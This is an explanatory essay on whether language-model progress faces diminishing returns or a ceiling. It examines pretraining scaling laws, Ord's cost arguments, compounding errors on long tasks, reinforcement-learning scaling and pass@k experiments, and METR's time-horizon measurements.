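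Critics of language models have changed their emphasis more than their conclusion. In September 2026 LeCun was still calling the models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy. Marcus wrote in October 2025 that anyone expecting the current paradigm to be close to AGI was "delusional". *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 13 November 2026) is mainly about rising training costs, profits that haven't arrived and falling share prices. In it Marcus admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He also allowed that the systems might be improving, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions invested in them, an objection that doesn't depend on language models having a ceiling.

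## Scaling laws for larger training runs

Marcus and his opponents both cite the scaling laws, formulas that describe how a language model's error falls as developers add parameters, data and compute. These laws are the most direct evidence of diminishing returns in AI. They are much weaker evidence of a ceiling, because they predict how well a model guesses the next piece of text, which is only loosely related to what it can do.

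### How researchers measured the curves

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and as many as 1.5 billion. Their training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads and writes. They recorded each model's loss, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with a loss of 3 is about as uncertain as someone guessing among 20 equally likely tokens, since e³ is about 20.

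Kaplan and colleagues found that, on graphs with logarithmic axes, the loss fell in nearly straight lines as parameters, data or compute increased, which is the pattern of a power law. They saw no sign of the lines levelling off. For compute C, the fitted law for the loss L was L = (C₀/C)^0.050, where C₀ is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by only 5%. At a fixed size, changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

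Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that model size and training data should grow equally as compute increases. With ten times the compute, a developer should increase each by about 3.2 times. The earlier team had advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much data. Their advice differed because of how they scheduled training. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to a network as training goes on, and the earlier team had used the same schedule for every run, whatever its length. This made training on less data look worse than it had to be. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run.

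"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) tested its prediction that a smaller model trained on more data would perform better. Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, used the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60%. An ordinary design change had produced a large gain at the same budget. Language models therefore weren't at a local maximum in 2022, even though every curve in this paper and in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) showed diminishing returns.

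Hoffmann and colleagues also proposed the formula that most later work uses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The term A/N^a is the loss added by using a finite network, since even a perfectly trained transformer of that size predicts worse than an ideal predictor. B/D^b is the loss added by training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. As N and D grow, these two terms shrink towards zero by smaller and smaller amounts, so returns diminish. If only N grows, B/D^b stays the same and the loss levels off above E.

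The original fitted values were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in a published graph and found that the fitted formula didn't match them. One of the original team's lead authors confirmed that the team's fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit has E = 1.82 instead of 1.69, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

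### The floor on loss

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the part that nobody could predict. A model whose loss reached E would predict text as well as possible, so E by itself does not limit capability.

Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding a random string of tokens to every text. Every model's loss would rise by the same amount, but no model would be less capable. They concluded that the loss's distance from the floor is more meaningful than the total loss, and that even a small reduction in that distance might significantly improve quality.

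But E depends on more than the text. Its formal definition assumes a limited amount of preceding text, and a longer context would make the next token easier to predict. A fitted curve also can't separate what is unpredictable from what this kind of network never learns at any size. If another architecture trained on the same text levelled off at a lower loss, scaling up the first one could not close the gap. That gap would be hard to measure. Correcting an error in the fitting program cut the estimate of how far Chinchilla's loss was above E by about a third, from about 0.23 to about 0.16.

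Kaplan and colleagues found that two of their laws gave contradictory predictions beyond roughly 10²⁴ operations of training compute, and they conjectured that transformer language models would reach their best performance around that point, give or take a factor of ten. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵, above the upper end of that range. Later models used more and kept improving, though partly for other reasons. The contradiction came mostly from their training recipe, in which data grew too slowly, rather than from the transformer itself. If data grow with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, the two laws run almost parallel.

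### The price of halving the loss

Ord's essay is about how little extra compute reduces loss. In one of the 2020 graphs, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold, which is easy to miss on logarithmic axes. The exponent implies the same ratio. If loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute, the compute required rises as the 20th power of the improvement, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Ord says computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it requires grow that steeply, since the powers they usually meet are 3 or lower.

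His arithmetic is right, but halving the loss is an odd way to measure progress. When loss falls from 6 to 3, the probability the model typically gives the correct token rises from about 0.25% to 5%, a twentyfold improvement. The 2020 law also has no floor term, so it implies that more compute can keep pushing the loss toward zero, even though text is partly unpredictable.

When the compute budget is divided optimally between model size and data, the loss above the floor E falls in inverse proportion to compute raised to the power ab/(a + b), which is about 0.18 for the corrected fit.

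| Quantity to halve | Fit | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole loss, from 6 to 3 | Kaplan and colleagues | About 1,000,000 times |
| Loss above the floor | Hoffmann and colleagues | About 88 times |
| Loss above the floor | Besiroglu and colleagues | About 49 times |
| Chinchilla's whole loss, about 1.97 | Besiroglu and colleagues | No amount is enough |

One halving still takes a large increase in compute, about 49 times as much, and two halvings take about 2,400 times as much. The million-fold figure refers to a different quantity, and anyone who quotes it should say so. Ord also notes that the Chinchilla curve bends away from a straight line, and infers that returns there are even worse than a power law. A floor alone would produce such a bend, because the constant E makes up a growing share of the remaining loss.

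He doesn't conclude that the spending was foolish. He says that the benefits of a better model may grow much faster than its technical scores, and that the laboratories had a lot of room to spend more.

### Constants and exponents

Ord accepts an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. But he objects that they change only the constant in the scaling law and leave the exponent as bad as before. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him for ordinary improvements, since removing a set of them barely changed the transformer's exponent.

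Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer a theory of why the exponents might be fixed. It has three parts:

- **Training time.** A function called softmax turns a model's scores into probabilities. As the model grows confident, softmax makes the learning signal fade, and the loss falls as training time to the power −1/3.
- **Width.** A network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. The resulting error is proportional to 1/width.
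- **Depth.** Layers make similar small corrections, and their errors partly average out, leaving an error proportional to 1/depth.

Together these make the loss above the floor fall as compute to the power −1/6, so halving that loss takes 64 times as much compute. The theory fits data from several model families, including Chinchilla, and its predicted factor of 64 is close to the 49 from the corrected fit. Liu and Gore call the theory a hypothesis that needs more verification. They think data and architecture change the coefficients but not the exponents.

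Other work traces the exponents to the data. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the exponent for data-limited training from two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict given more of the preceding text. The predictions matched experiments with small transformers on two datasets. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that the data exponent fell steadily as the training data became more complex. It also suggests that the power law in model size might disappear with ideal tuning at every size, because small networks often fail to learn things they have the capacity to represent.

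A better architecture has changed the exponent at least once. Gundlach and colleagues measured a steeper exponent for transformers than for LSTMs. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that the difference arises later in a passage, where there is more context to use. LSTMs predicted the early tokens just as well as transformers did. Hoffmann and colleagues urged developers to look for designs with higher exponents. If a and b were both 1/2, a value they take from simpler theoretical cases, halving the loss above the floor would take 16 times the compute.

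Ord also undervalues reductions in the scaling law's coefficient. When exponents are this small, a slightly lower coefficient saves a lot of compute. Under Liu and Gore's law, a 10% reduction in the coefficient cuts the compute needed for a given loss by almost half. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed to a third every year, it would halve Chinchilla's distance from the floor in about three and a half years with no extra compute. Ord compares algorithmic progress to lowering the constant in an exponential-time algorithm. That is a fair criticism of a one-time improvement, but algorithms have kept improving.

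### From high costs to a better design

Ord ends his essay by suggesting that such inefficiency may be a sign that other approaches scale much better. He infers part of the local-maximum claim from diminishing returns, and whether this inference is valid depends on what determines the scaling exponents.

Liu and Gore describe what they call the mainstream view, in which a network learns common patterns first and rarer ones later, so each further gain requires more examples. If that view is right, any design that learned from the same text might face similar diminishing returns, and seeing them would be no reason to expect a better design. If Liu and Gore are right, the diminishing returns come from softmax and the way computation is shared across layers, and a design without those features might avoid them. They hope that research on current scaling exponents will lead to a better class of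 model, but they haven't found one.

Ord's example of a better design is the human mind, which doesn't need an internet's worth of data. But LeCun (2024) estimates in *Objective-Driven AI* that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times the data in a language model's training text. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, and a child's brain also starts with whatever evolution built into it. The comparison shows that general intelligence is possible without reading the internet, but not how much compute or experience an efficient learner would need.

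Proof that a better design exists wouldn't show that the present one is at a local maximum, because by Ord's figure ordinary refinements still cut the compute needed by two-thirds every year. Steeply diminishing returns are a good reason to fund the search for other designs, but they aren't evidence that developers have run out of ways to improve the present one.

### From loss to skill

A model can go from almost always failing at hard problems to almost always succeeding without a visible change in its loss, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether the answer to a hard problem is right. If a better model raises the probability of the correct token there from 1% to 99%, its loss on those tokens falls by about 4.6, but its average loss falls by only 0.0046. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss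 varies by about 0.02 between runs of the same model just because of their random starting points, which is more than four times the improvement.

Lower loss also doesn't improve every skill. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a standard collection, but it did worse on four of the 62 tasks in BIG-bench, a varied set of tests.

Loss tracks capability most closely when models train on the same kind of data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that such models have similar capabilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size, amount of data or architecture. With a better scaling law, models need less compute to reach each of those capabilities. But the relationship between loss and capability varies widely between tasks, and on some tasks a model can get worse as its loss falls.

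*LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the choice of pretraining data affects how training loss translates into loss on other tests more than anything else does. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that models trained with equal compute on different data can have different skills. Researchers usually hold architecture and data constant when they fit scaling laws, as *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes, and laws fitted this way can't show what developers could gain from a better mix of data.

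Forecasts of particular skills are unreliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. The loss curve alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a given skill is still improving, whether loss is flattening or still falling on schedule.

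### Errors over many steps

Small gains in accuracy can be worth much more on long tasks than on short ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) models a task as n steps, where the system gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = 0.5 gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p, the number of steps at which the system finishes half the time.

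| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | About 69 | 1 |
| 99.5% | About 138 | About 2 |
| 99.9% | About 693 | About 10 |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds 69 steps at 50% success, and raising it from 99.5% to 99.9% adds another 555. When errors are rare, n is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. The last column is relevant to Marcus's complaint about reliability. In this model, requiring 99% success instead of 50% makes tasks about 69 times shorter at every level of accuracy, but the length still grows at the same rate.

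The formula explains how scores on short questions can level off while the length of feasible tasks grows exponentially over time, as long as the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals. Compute still has diminishing returns. If the error rate fell with compute as fast as the loss above the floor does in the corrected Chinchilla fit, ten times the compute would make tasks only about 1.5 times longer. Even a small minimum error rate would also limit task length. A design that could never get its error rate below 0.1% could never pass 693 steps at 50% success, however much compute it had.

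To test real models, Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers, and at each turn it looks up a word and adds its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without writing out their reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer, and the benefit of size did not visibly decline, although no family had more than four sizes to compare.

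Accuracy also fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes later, and larger models were just as susceptible. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't have this problem. Increasing model size hadn't removed the fault, but a change developers were already making did, as one would expect if the design was not at a local maximum. In a version of the task with many additions in one turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy. If the formula applied, that would mean about one mistake per 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues warn that success on such a simple task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

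LeCun uses the same formula to argue that language models are "doomed". If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He writes in his slides that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". A forum reply, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, gives the pessimistic reading that halving the error rate "merely doubles" the length of a coherent answer. Sinha and colleagues see the same doubling as good news. LeCun's formula limits length for a fixed e, so to show that language models have a ceiling, he would have to show that e can't keep falling.

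Both arguments assume that errors are independent, as Sinha and colleagues state and as an earlier version of LeCun's slide did, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Suppose instead that a system gets 1% of steps wrong on average, but all its mistakes occur in the tenth of its tasks where it misunderstood the question. It would complete the other 90% at any length, whereas independent errors at the same rate would make half of all tasks fail by step 69. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) similarly argues that LeCun's formula is accurate only when errors are independent. It adds that taking several answers from a model and keeping the most common one improves accuracy, which wouldn't happen if errors simply accumulated.

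*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists two more assumptions, that the error rate is constant and that the system can't recover from a mistake. The second is doubtful for a model that can run its code or check a proof. If a system has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, once it has, a 10% chance of recovering at each later step, it has about a 91% chance of being on track at step 1,000. Without recovery, the chance is about 0.004%. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to the success rates of systems that have a checker, but hasn't published results. If the formula with recovery fits better, LeCun's "major redesign" may amount to giving the model a way to test its work, which developers of programming agents already do.

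## Experiments on reinforcement learning

Developers also use automatic checks when training models with reinforcement learning (RL). In mathematics, a program compares each of the model's answers with the known one, and for code it runs a set of tests. RL researchers can therefore track the share of problems a model solves instead of its loss. That share can't exceed 100%, so its curve eventually flattens. The important questions are where it flattens and whether ordinary changes to the training method move that point.

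### A ceiling for each recipe

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour.) Most of their runs trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems. Every 100 training steps they tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted this curve to the average pass rate R:

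R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling on the pass rate. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point. A determines how good the model can become, while C_mid and B determine how quickly it gets there.

In the example below, recipe X has A = 0.52, C_mid = 1,000 and B = 2, and recipe Y has A = 0.61, C_mid = 3,000 and B = 1.5. Both start at 0.30. The two values of A come from Khatri and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented.

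| GPU-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2,000 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 5,000 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 16,000 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 100,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

A developer who compared the recipes at 2,000 GPU-hours would choose X, which would later stall. The researchers saw the same pattern in real runs. When they let the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000, it needed 11,272 GPU-hours instead of 2,542 to make half its gain, but the ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645.

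The ceiling, A, rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the researchers increased the numerical precision of the network's last layer. They used some chips to generate the model's attempts and others to update its weights. The two groups ran different software, so they computed slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training rule uses the ratio of those probabilities to weight what the model learns from each token, so small discrepancies distort the learning. Computing the last layer with 32-bit numbers on both groups of chips reduced the mismatch. Anyone who had seen only the earlier curve might have taken 0.52 for the limit of RL on a model that size.

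The researchers then combined their best choices in one recipe, ScaleRL, and reran it several times, reversing one choice each time. Removing the precision fix hardly changed the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling, although the fix still helped a larger model. The other reversals also left the ceiling within the margin of error, about 0.02, and mainly affected speed. The fixes together therefore help less than the sum of their separate benefits, probably because several of them correct the same instability.

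These reversals come close to a direct test for a local maximum, because each produces a neighbouring design. None had a clearly higher ceiling than ScaleRL, but they all went back to older choices. Other changes did raise the ceiling, so ScaleRL wasn't at a local maximum, even though it was the best of the recipes compared. Larger batches of problems raised the ceiling to 0.645. Using Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, raised it to 0.71, and Scout needed only a sixth of the RL compute to overtake the smaller model.

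The researchers did find a local maximum on a smaller scale. DAPO, a popular training rule, limits how far an update can raise a token's probability. As they loosened the limit, the ceiling rose to a peak and then fell. An engineer who could adjust only that number would get stuck at that peak. Replacing DAPO with another rule, CISPO, raised the ceiling considerably in the early tests but barely changed it once the other fixes were in place.

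All these ceilings apply only to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Extra compute meant training on the same 52,000 problems again, so the curves may have flattened partly because the model had little left to learn from them. That would make new problems the scarce input. Khatri and colleagues leave the effect of more training data to future work.

### How far to trust a fitted ceiling

The curves predicted later results well. The researchers fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and correctly forecast the pass rate up to 100,000, though that was only a doubling of compute. A forecast for Scout went further, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, a factor of 2.8. By the fitted values, the largest run had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would make 98% by 100,000, so the forecast covered only about a twentieth of that gain.

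This run was a better test of the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the same results gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. The S-shaped curve gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near there. When the researchers started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve's stayed at 0.645. The S-shaped curve was clearly the better choice for this run, but someone who had stopped at 50,000 GPU-hours and fitted a power law, which is also a standard formula, could have been badly wrong about the ceiling.

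A ceiling is even harder to detect earlier in a run, because an S-shaped curve is nearly straight in the middle when compute is on a logarithmic axis. Recipe Y reaches 0.381 at 1,500 GPU-hours, 0.455 at 3,000 and 0.529 at 6,000, a gain of 0.074 with each doubling. A straight line, which has no ceiling, fits those three points perfectly. At 12,000 GPU-hours the line predicts 0.603 and recipe Y reaches 0.576, a difference not much larger than the 0.02 margin of error in the real experiments. The difference is obvious at 24,000 GPU-hours, where the line predicts 0.677 and recipe Y reaches 0.597.

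Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with real models in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted an S-shaped curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued to step 350, which took almost twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the straight line must eventually fail, but the mathematics-only run gave the researchers no good way to estimate where.

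Both curves also predicted scores better in mathematics than in coding and planning, where progress was more erratic. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to scores on problems from the same collection they trained on, so their forecasts mostly cover improvement on one kind of problem.

### Whether RL goes beyond the base model

RL might have another kind of ceiling. If RL only makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already produce, the base model (the model before RL) limits what RL can achieve, whatever the recipe.

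*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one 30% of the time and the harder one 1% of the time. RL raises the first figure to 90% but reduces the second to 0.01%. The average score on one attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model scores about 96% and the RL-trained model about 51%, because the base model usually solves the harder problem at least once and the trained model rarely does.

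Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family, with RL-trained versions of the same models. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose to the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. In another experiment, RL raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

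A model with hundreds of attempts can guess the answer to a maths problem, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions the models had solved. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

They also tried six RL algorithms. With each one, the trained model's single-attempt score stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, raised scores at every number of attempts tested. This resembles a local maximum, because similar designs did about equally well and a different method did clearly better. But distillation is also routine work, and it can't advance the frontier alone because the strongest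 model has no stronger model to learn from.

An experiment called ProRL had the opposite result. According to Khatri and colleagues, ProRL trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, with extra measures to keep training stable. ProRL reported that the model found solution strategies beyond its base model's abilities. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model could eventually surpass its base model with more RL.

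The October 2026 experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that both results can be right. The researchers used RL to train a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and Google's Gemma model with 12 billion. In mathematics, RL often raised the single-attempt score and lowered pass@1024. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the Qwen base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On one set of programming problems, whether pass@1024 rose or fell depended on whether the training data included code as well as mathematics.

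Their explanation is that RL changes how often a model uses each of its strategies. Training favours strategies that work on the training problems. If a new problem needs one of those strategies, the model succeeds more often, so it can solve more such problems within 1,024 attempts. If the problem needs a strategy that training has suppressed, the model stops solving a problem it could occasionally solve before. On this account, pass@k can rise or fall without the model learning any new strategy.

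They also compared the methods the Qwen model used on 240 questions before and after RL. In 16 attempts at a question, the average number of different methods fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that hadn't appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. For one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is usually much faster. This doesn't prove that binary search was new to the model, because a base model that used it 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not using it in 16 attempts.

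### Why failed attempts can't prove a ceiling

More attempts reduce that uncertainty, but no finite number of failures can show that the success rate is zero. If a model fails a problem 1,024 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A model that succeeds 0.03% of the time has about a three-in-four chance of failing all 1,024 attempts.

A base model's chance of producing a given solution is never zero in principle, because a language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability. In that sense, every solution anyone will ever write, including those from an RL-trained model, was already available to its base model. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce the right answer if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large. Their claim is about practical numbers of attempts, since their base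 models succeeded within 128 or 1,024. But they and Cheng and colleagues both used a common sampling setting that excludes the least likely tokens at each step, so some solutions couldn't appear however many times they sampled.

Making existing behaviour more likely can also create an ability that nobody could have found by sampling. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It completes the whole task once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice never. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the task 12% of the time. This is a strong reason not to extend results from single maths problems to the long tasks that developers now train agents on.

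Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* similarly notes that RL can let a model do tasks it previously couldn't do with any amount of inference compute.

Pass@k is also a useful measure only if something can recognise the right answer among the k attempts. A test suite can do that for code, but a person who asks for legal advice and gets 1,024 different answers can't tell which one is correct. For that person, an RL-trained model that is right more often on the first attempt is better, even if its pass@1024 has fallen.

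### Problems the model never solves in training

A drop in pass@k is still a loss wherever a checker is available, and it has a plausible cause. In a common form of RL, the model makes a small group of attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that these are the problems a model would have to learn from to go beyond its present limits.

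Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that if a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time. Meanwhile, learning from easier problems also changes how the model handles the hard one, because all its skills share the same weights. A rare correct approach can therefore disappear before training has sampled and rewarded it often enough. Zhou tested a small remedy that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on any problem the base model hadn't solved in eight attempts. This improved both single-attempt and many-attempt scores compared with ordinary RL. Zhou says the method only preserves abilities the base model already has.

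Cai and colleagues tried to add new abilities. They found problems that a model solved only after dozens of attempts, or not at all in 256, and had a teacher supply worked solutions to 20 of them. They trained the model on those solutions, then applied RL, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

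This suggests that the limit set by the base model is easy to raise in small models, since a few dozen examples were enough to give RL something to reward. It isn't evidence that RL alone can exceed its base model, because the new solutions came from the teacher. But developers of frontier systems could pay experts to write examples for problems their models can't solve. If that works at larger scale, the base model limits the RL stage but not the approach as a whole.

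### Ord's estimate of the cost

Frontier developers publish little about their RL runs, so outsiders have to work from the charts in product announcements. In an October 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord used these charts to estimate how quickly the returns from scaling RL diminish.

Ord's main source was a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They showed scores on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from both compute axes, but Ord judged that each covered a hundredfold range. Over that range, increasing inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while increasing RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. A later chart of o1 and its successor o3 showed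 roughly the same rate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

Ord then compared RL with pretraining. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each generation used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Earlier estimates had found that increasing inference compute about 1,000 times gives a similar improvement. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same improvement, it would take about a million times the RL compute.

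At first, developers could greatly increase RL compute without adding much to total training compute, because they did so little RL. Raising RL compute tenfold, from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, increases the total by only about 9%. Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that other developers weren't far behind. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase in RL without a large rise in total compute.

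His argument is about diminishing returns and limited budgets, and it does not require a ceiling near present performance. The points on OpenAI's charts lay roughly on straight lines, which he presumes are the middle of a longer S-shaped curve.

The direction of his result is more reliable than the numbers. He read the slopes from unlabelled charts from one company, mostly showing results on one contest, and o3 may have differed from o1 in more than its RL compute. The millionfold figure is also very sensitive to the ratio of the slopes. If RL needed one and a half times as many factors of ten as inference, the figure would be about 30,000. Epoch AI agrees that inference compute is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve, but calls the data on RL scaling thin and thinks RL has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. The ScaleRL experiments make that plausible,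 since a better recipe raised both the speed of learning and the performance ceiling.

Ord also suggested that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. Frontier models have improved a great deal since then, as their scores on ARC-AGI-3 show, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from RL.

### From small models to frontier systems

The open experiments are much easier to interpret than OpenAI's charts, but they may not represent frontier systems. Apart from Scout, all the models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Most belonged to the Qwen family, which matters because Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen and Gemma sometimes changed in opposite directions after the same training. The tasks were mostly maths and programming problems that a model answers in one go. Agents that use tools and react to the results get new information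 as they work, and Yue and colleagues suggest that their models may have learned nothing new partly because they lacked such interaction.

Khatri and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for its R1-Zero model, or 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. Their own largest run used the same number of hours on newer chips. OpenAI and xAI have each increased RL compute about tenfold or more from one reasoning model to the next, so results at this scale may describe an early stage of those companies' RL scaling.

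The two kinds of evidence also imply very different curves. In the largest runs by Khatri and colleagues, the exponent B was between 1.09 and 2.44, which means that going from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes 3 to 13 times as much compute. On OpenAI's charts, as Ord reads them, going from a score of 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but that can't explain so large a gap.

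Frontier recipes may approach their ceilings much more gradually. Or OpenAI may have kept changing things that the ScaleRL runs held constant, such as the supply of problems, and raised the ceiling each time before reaching it. A series of short S-shaped curves, each slightly higher than the last, would then look like one long, slow climb. The first explanation would mean that the training method itself requires so much compute, while the second would mean that the charts record ordinary improvements to a design that wasn't at a local maximum. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show which is right.

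## Curves fitted to capability over time

Developers publish little about the compute behind a frontier model, but its release date is public. The best-known charts of AI progress therefore plot capability against time. These charts show neither resources nor design, so they can't directly distinguish diminishing returns from a local maximum. People look for a bend in the curve as a sign that progress has started to level off.

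### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks behind METR's time horizons come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a program can score the results. To find how long each task takes a person, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the suite that METR used for most of 2026, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

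Each model attempts every task about six times, and METR fits a curve of this form to its results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

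METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. That is how long people need for tasks on which the model succeeds about half the time on average, not how long the model works. But its chance of success wasn't 50% on every task near that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its failure rate therefore came from particular tasks it couldn't do, and only part from random slips.

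*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the series up to Claude Opus 4.6, and METR and news reports extend it.

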